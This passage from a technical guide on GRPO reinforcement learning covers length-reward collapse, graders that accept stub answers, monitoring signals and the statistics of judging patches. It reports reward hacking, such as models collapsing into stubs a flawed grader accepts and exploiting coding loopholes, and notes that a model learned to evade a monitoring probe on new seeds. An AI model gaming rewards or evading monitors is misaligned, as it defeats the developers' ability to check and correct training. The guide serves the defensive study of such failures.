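Some runs collapse because the developer deliberately rewards short outputs, and in those runs the cause is easier to remove. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems for 1,200 steps with groups of 16. Correct answers always earned a bonus for brevity. The team varied the weight of a separate length term for wrong answers and tested the models on MATH-500:

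| Weight of the length term for wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, one random seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, another seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with the extra term collapsed, even at the smallest weight. Across all the rewards compared, training collapsed with all eight that included a continuous length term on wrong answers and with one of the six that did not.

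Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's normalisation. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and longer ones are penalised slightly more, their rewards differ only by length, and normalisation turns even a tiny penalty into a large advantage for the shortest answers. The same thing probably happened when Yuan's team used the Kimi length reward from the start.

In a group of 16, the advantages can't exceed the square root of 15, about 3.9, even when the answers have nearly the same length. The paper overstates this step of the argument by describing them as growing to infinity in that case.

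The paper's explanation also depends on long wrong answers losing more reward, but under the formula printed for the three runs, short ones lose more. Either the printed formula has a mistake or the explanation doesn't fit those runs. Another run is easier to interpret because it subtracted up to 0.3 from the reward for every answer, right or wrong, in proportion to its length. It ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens, which supports the explanation.

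Limiting the length reward to correct answers wasn't always enough. In the second seed, accuracy fell from 87.8% at step 400 to 67.8% at step 800. When all 16 answers to a problem are correct, their rewards again differ only by length, so the model may have learned to write too little on easy problems and then done the same on other problems, as with ShorterBetter.

The team's remedy, ACOER, adjusts the bonus during training. It compares length with the moving average length of recent correct answers instead of a fixed limit. The bonus starts small and grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds. If accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points or more over the last 100 steps, the bonus shrinks by 5% at a time.

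With ACOER, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with an average of 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The result also seems to come from one run, which may not be enough to show that training is stable, since a fixed bonus looked fairly stable with only one of its two seeds. Training on correctness alone kept accuracy at 88.8% and still cut the average to 4,091 tokens, so a developer who doesn't need such short answers can leave out the length reward.

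A length term on wrong answers may be less dangerous when their rewards also differ for other reasons. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* applied a length penalty to every completion, right or wrong, without causing a collapse. This is probably because the rubric also gave wrong answers different scores from one another, so length was seldom the only difference.

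Like Short-RL, ACOER needs a reliable grader, because an empty string that passes as correct would earn the largest bonus for brevity.

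## How can one tell whether a patch was worth adopting?

The most direct test is to train with and without the patch, using both the flawed grader and a sound one, and compare accuracy on held-out problems. A patch is worth adopting if it saves more accuracy by preventing collapses than it loses in healthy runs. This depends on how often runs collapse, which takes more than a handful of runs to estimate, and on whether somebody would notice a collapse in time to restart. If collapses are easy to spot, a permanent patch is often not worth adopting.

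### Four sets of runs

The full comparison has four cells:

| | Flawed grader | Sound grader |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | How often runs collapse | How well a healthy run does |
| Patch | How many collapses remain | What the patch costs a healthy run |

To judge a patch, one has to compare runs that are the same in everything but the patch. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs on coding problems with loopholes. It found that the order of the prompts, the number of completions per prompt or the learning rate could change the point in training at which hacking took over.

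Wong and colleagues came closest to this design, with three of the four cells, lacking only the patched run without the loophole. They tested every model with the loophole disabled and reported the share of runs that hacked or degenerated separately from average performance.

Each cell should use the same random seeds, which fix the order of the training data, so that one can compare runs in pairs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant on three paired seeds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the variant led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard deviation of these differences is about 0.2, but it would be about 0.8 for unpaired runs with the same spread. Pairing probably helps less with collapses, because two runs become less similar once the patch has changed a few completions.

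A developer who chose the threshold after studying some collapsed runs should also test it on new seeds. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three unpatched runs and used it as a monitor. When they reran those three seeds, the model didn't learn to evade the probe. The model did learn to evade it on seven new seeds, although the probe still suppressed the hacking.

The test should match how people will use the model, leaving out the generation floor or the training instruction if it won't be present in actual use. It should include questions with short correct answers, because a length patch does the most harm there. Verma gives the margin of error for a score near 50% as about 16 points with 36 test questions, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000.

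### Why the training reward misleads

A zero-reward rule changes how the software scores completions, so the reward curves of patched and unpatched runs measure different things. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and half of its correct answers fall below the length threshold. With an accurate grader, the same model's average reward is 0.60 without the rule and 0.30 with it. If the model then learns to pad its short answers, its reward rises back to 0.60, even though it still answers only 60% of questions correctly.

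A flawed grader causes the opposite error. An unpatched run that has collapsed into producing stubs the grader accepts gets a reward of 1.0, while a patched run that really solves 40% of its problems gets 0.40.

Even without a patch, reward is a poor guide to accuracy. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's reward held at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A validation set helps only if its grader is sound. *LEGO-RL* (2026) could confirm a coding agent's collapse because the agent's held-out reward fell from 0.230 to 0.014 along with its training reward. If the validation grader accepts stubs as the training grader does, a collapse will look like success on both curves.

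### Signals to log

Five measurements cover most of what a developer needs to see during a run:

| Signal | What it shows | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of completions that are short and have a high reward | Whether stubs are earning reward | Correct short answers |
| Length at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | A few stubs, or a cluster just above the threshold | Ordinary changes in style |
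| Share of groups with no spread in reward | How much of the batch teaches nothing | Very easy or very hard prompts |
| KL divergence from the reference model | How far the model has moved | Successful learning |
| Held-out accuracy, scored by a sound grader | Whether the model still does the task | Chance, if the test is small |

The first measure is the most specific to this problem, and the software already has both numbers used to calculate it. The score should be the original grader's, before any patch changes it.

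Average length can hide the start of a collapse. If 10% of completions become one-token stubs and the rest stay at 400 tokens, the mean falls by only 10%, to about 360, while the 5th percentile falls from 400 to 1. Ordinary variation in the mean can be as large as that 10% drop. In *QLPO* (2026), the average length of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers after GRPO had a standard deviation of 1,076 tokens across three seeds, about 12% of the 9,256-token mean, although accuracy varied by only half a point.

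KL thresholds don't transfer easily between projects. Verma suggests a maximum of about 0.5, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a value above 15 as a sign of hacking. The figures presumably differ because one is per token and the other per completion. Comparing a run's KL with its own starting value is safer. In *LEGO-RL*, for example, the KL term rose to 150 times its initial level.

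Loss curves are less useful. Cui and colleagues found that loss and advantage settled as smoothly in their collapsed distillation run as in a successful one. The collapse was visible in the length and repetition of the completions.

### How much warning the signals give

Verma reports that such signals usually change 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. This comes from one practitioner's runs, but a more formal test gave a similar result. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a text game of household tasks, with a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. The models drifted into situations where they predicted everything correctly without completing any tasks.

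Wang wrote a warning rule based on four collapsed runs. It triggered when entropy (the variety in the model's choice of tokens) declined, predictions were nearly perfect, and episodes were close to the maximum length. The rule gave 13, 53 and 73 steps of warning on three further collapses, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% and the false-alarm rate as high as 36% (one-sided 95% bounds).

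Combining signals is important because low entropy alone doesn't show that a run is failing. Verma advises intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. That rule would probably have stopped one of Wang's better runs, in which entropy fell to 0.04 before the success rate rose from 28% to 59% within about seven steps.

A rule made for one kind of collapse can also miss another. When Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the predictions as a separate loss instead of a reward, one run's responses shrank from 179 tokens to 36 and its success rate fell to zero. The episodes didn't reach their maximum length, so the rule would not have caught this collapse, though a count of short outputs might have.

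Predicting failure from the beginning of a run is even harder. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models and statistical forecasters the first 20% of real training runs, and none reliably predicted which runs would fail. Their input was mostly a single curve and a description of the run. A developer who keeps monitoring the run and logs short completions with high reward has better information.

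### How few runs mislead

If, for example, 20% of unpatched runs collapse, the chance that five in a row stay healthy is 0.8^5, or 33%. Five healthy runs after adding a patch are therefore little evidence that it works. The next table extends this calculation to other numbers of runs. Its last column gives the highest collapse rate compatible with seeing no collapse in n runs at 95% confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

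| Runs, none of which collapsed | Chance of this if the true rate is 20% | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 14 | 4% | 19% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 10% |

Ten patched runs without a collapse don't rule out a true collapse rate of 20%. An experiment would need about 200 runs with the patch and 200 without to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the patch cuts the rate from 20% to 10%.

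Fewer runs are needed if the test environment is so easy to hack that most unpatched runs collapse. On Wong and colleagues' hard coding problems, all ten unpatched runs hacked. If a patch cuts that rate from 100% to 50%, about a dozen runs with the patch and a dozen without are enough to show the difference. But a patch that halves the collapse rate there may not halve it in the real environment. Recording when each run collapses also helps, since a patch may only delay collapse. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which half of the completions are hacks. Estimates of the median step from five real runs had an average error of about 24%.

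Measuring how much a patch harms healthy runs also takes many seeds, though how many is disputed. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, and calculates that detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per condition, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six mathematics benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.4 points. At that level, two or three runs would be enough to detect a 3-point drop. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs can be too low by a factor of six, and if the true value were 2.5 points, detecting the same drop would take 11 runs per condition.

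The sensible first step is to repeat the unpatched setup with new seeds and see how much the results vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project on supervised fine-tuning, calls this variation the noise floor. It was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of how far a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning, so any one of them alone could have supported a confident and wrong conclusion.

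### Weighing the two effects

All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Let 20% of unpatched runs collapse, and let a collapse lose 50 points of accuracy. The patch prevents half of the collapses and costs healthy runs 3 points:

- expected gain: 0.20 × 0.5 × 50 = 5 points per run
- expected cost: 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 points per run

The patch is worth adopting, with a net gain of 2.6 points. (If the rescued runs also end up 3 points lower, the net gain is 2.3.) The result depends strongly on the collapse rate:

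| Runs that collapse without the patch | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25 | 2.85 | −1.6 |
| 11% | 2.75 | 2.67 | +0.1 |
| 20% | 5.00 | 2.40 | +2.6 |
| 50% | 12.50 | 1.50 | +11.0 |

The break-even failure rate is about 11%. Ten healthy unpatched runs aren't enough to tell whether a project's rate is above or below that, since they are compatible with any rate up to 26%.

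About 700 runs of each kind would be needed to detect the net gain of 2.6 points by comparing the average accuracy of patched and unpatched runs in the real environment. The occasional loss of 50 points makes these averages highly variable. The design therefore separately measures collapses and how much the patch lowers accuracy in healthy runs.

### Restarting collapsed runs

The calculation assumes that a collapsed run is the final product. Usually someone can stop the run and start again, in which case the collapse wastes only compute.

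With the same illustrative rates, suppose that the developer spots every collapse, on average halfway through the run. There are then 0.25 failed runs for each finished one, which adds about 12.5% to the compute. With the patch, failed runs add about 5.6%. The patch therefore saves about 7% of a run's compute but makes every finished model 3 points worse, a trade few developers would accept. If monitoring misses half of the collapses, the patch gains about as much accuracy as it loses.

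Restarting takes more compute when there are false alarms. If one healthy run in eleven is also stopped halfway, the extra compute without the patch rises from 12.5% to about 19%. A false alarm can also lead someone to stop a run that would have produced a good model. One of Wang's 8-billion-parameter runs scored zero on three evaluations in a row, between steps 20 and 30, then recovered and reached 85% in the final test. Two other runs with the same settings fell to zero and stayed there, one of them after reaching 71.9%.

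Training can sometimes restart from a checkpoint instead of from the beginning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends returning to the last clean checkpoint and doubling the KL coefficient. The checkpoint has to come from before the collapse, since Wang could not revive collapsed models by training for 120 more steps, phasing out the extra reward or changing the normalisation. A checkpoint can have good accuracy while already producing many stubs, so it is worth checking their share before resuming.

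If nearly every run collapses, the developer would do better to repair the grader than to keep restarting. At a collapse rate of 90%, it takes ten attempts on average to get one healthy run.

### Switching the patch on when needed

A patch can also stay off until the signals indicate that it is needed, which leaves most healthy runs unaffected. In the illustrative example, with a false alarm in one healthy run out of eleven, the patch's expected harm falls from 2.4 points to about 0.2. If a patch switched on in time works as well as one that is on from the start, switching it on only after an alarm is better than leaving it on permanently, as long as the alarm catches more than about 56% of collapses early enough.

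The trigger has to be quick, because the most common word in Prime Intellect's experiment took only 11 steps to spread to half of the stories. The share of rewarded stubs needs little averaging across steps. If 0.4% of completions are normally stubs, a step with 256 completions should have about one, so 13 in a single step (5%) would be a clear warning. On tasks with short correct answers, someone should read a few of these completions before switching the patch on.

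*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a gradual version for training driving policies. Each constraint, such as staying on the drivable area, has a penalty weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once the policy meets it. A simple rule of this kind for stubs would be

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (s − s_max))

where λ is the penalty, s is the current share of rewarded stubs, s_max is the share the developer will tolerate, and η sets how fast the penalty changes.

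GRPO's normalisation can prevent the penalty from taking effect gradually. If the grader gives a stub a 1 and the other seven completions fail, the stub's advantage stays at +2.65 until λ reaches 1, then drops to −2.65. The driving experiments had a related problem when the rewards were added before normalising. The policy stayed below its limit throughout training, even with the weight near its maximum. Normalising each reward separately and then adding the weighted advantages worked better. In the stub example, this gives an advantage of (1 − λ) × 2.65, which falls steadily as λ rises. Verma warns that separate normalisation can weaken the signal for correctness, but in a healthy run λ is zero, so the penalty has no effect.

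A mask can be conditional in the same way. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) reused each batch of completions for about a thousand updates, which normally destabilises training. Its mask drops a completion only if it has a negative advantage and contains a token that has become less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when the model wrote it. With this mask, training matched or exceeded ordinary GRPO on four of five models and took about two thirds of the time on average. The instability was of a different kind, but the example shows that a patch can prevent a collapse while leaving most completions unaffected.

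The choice of patch for stubs matters more when the patch is added late, because a reward of −1, unlike a zero-reward rule, can help a partly collapsed run recover before any honest attempt succeeds.
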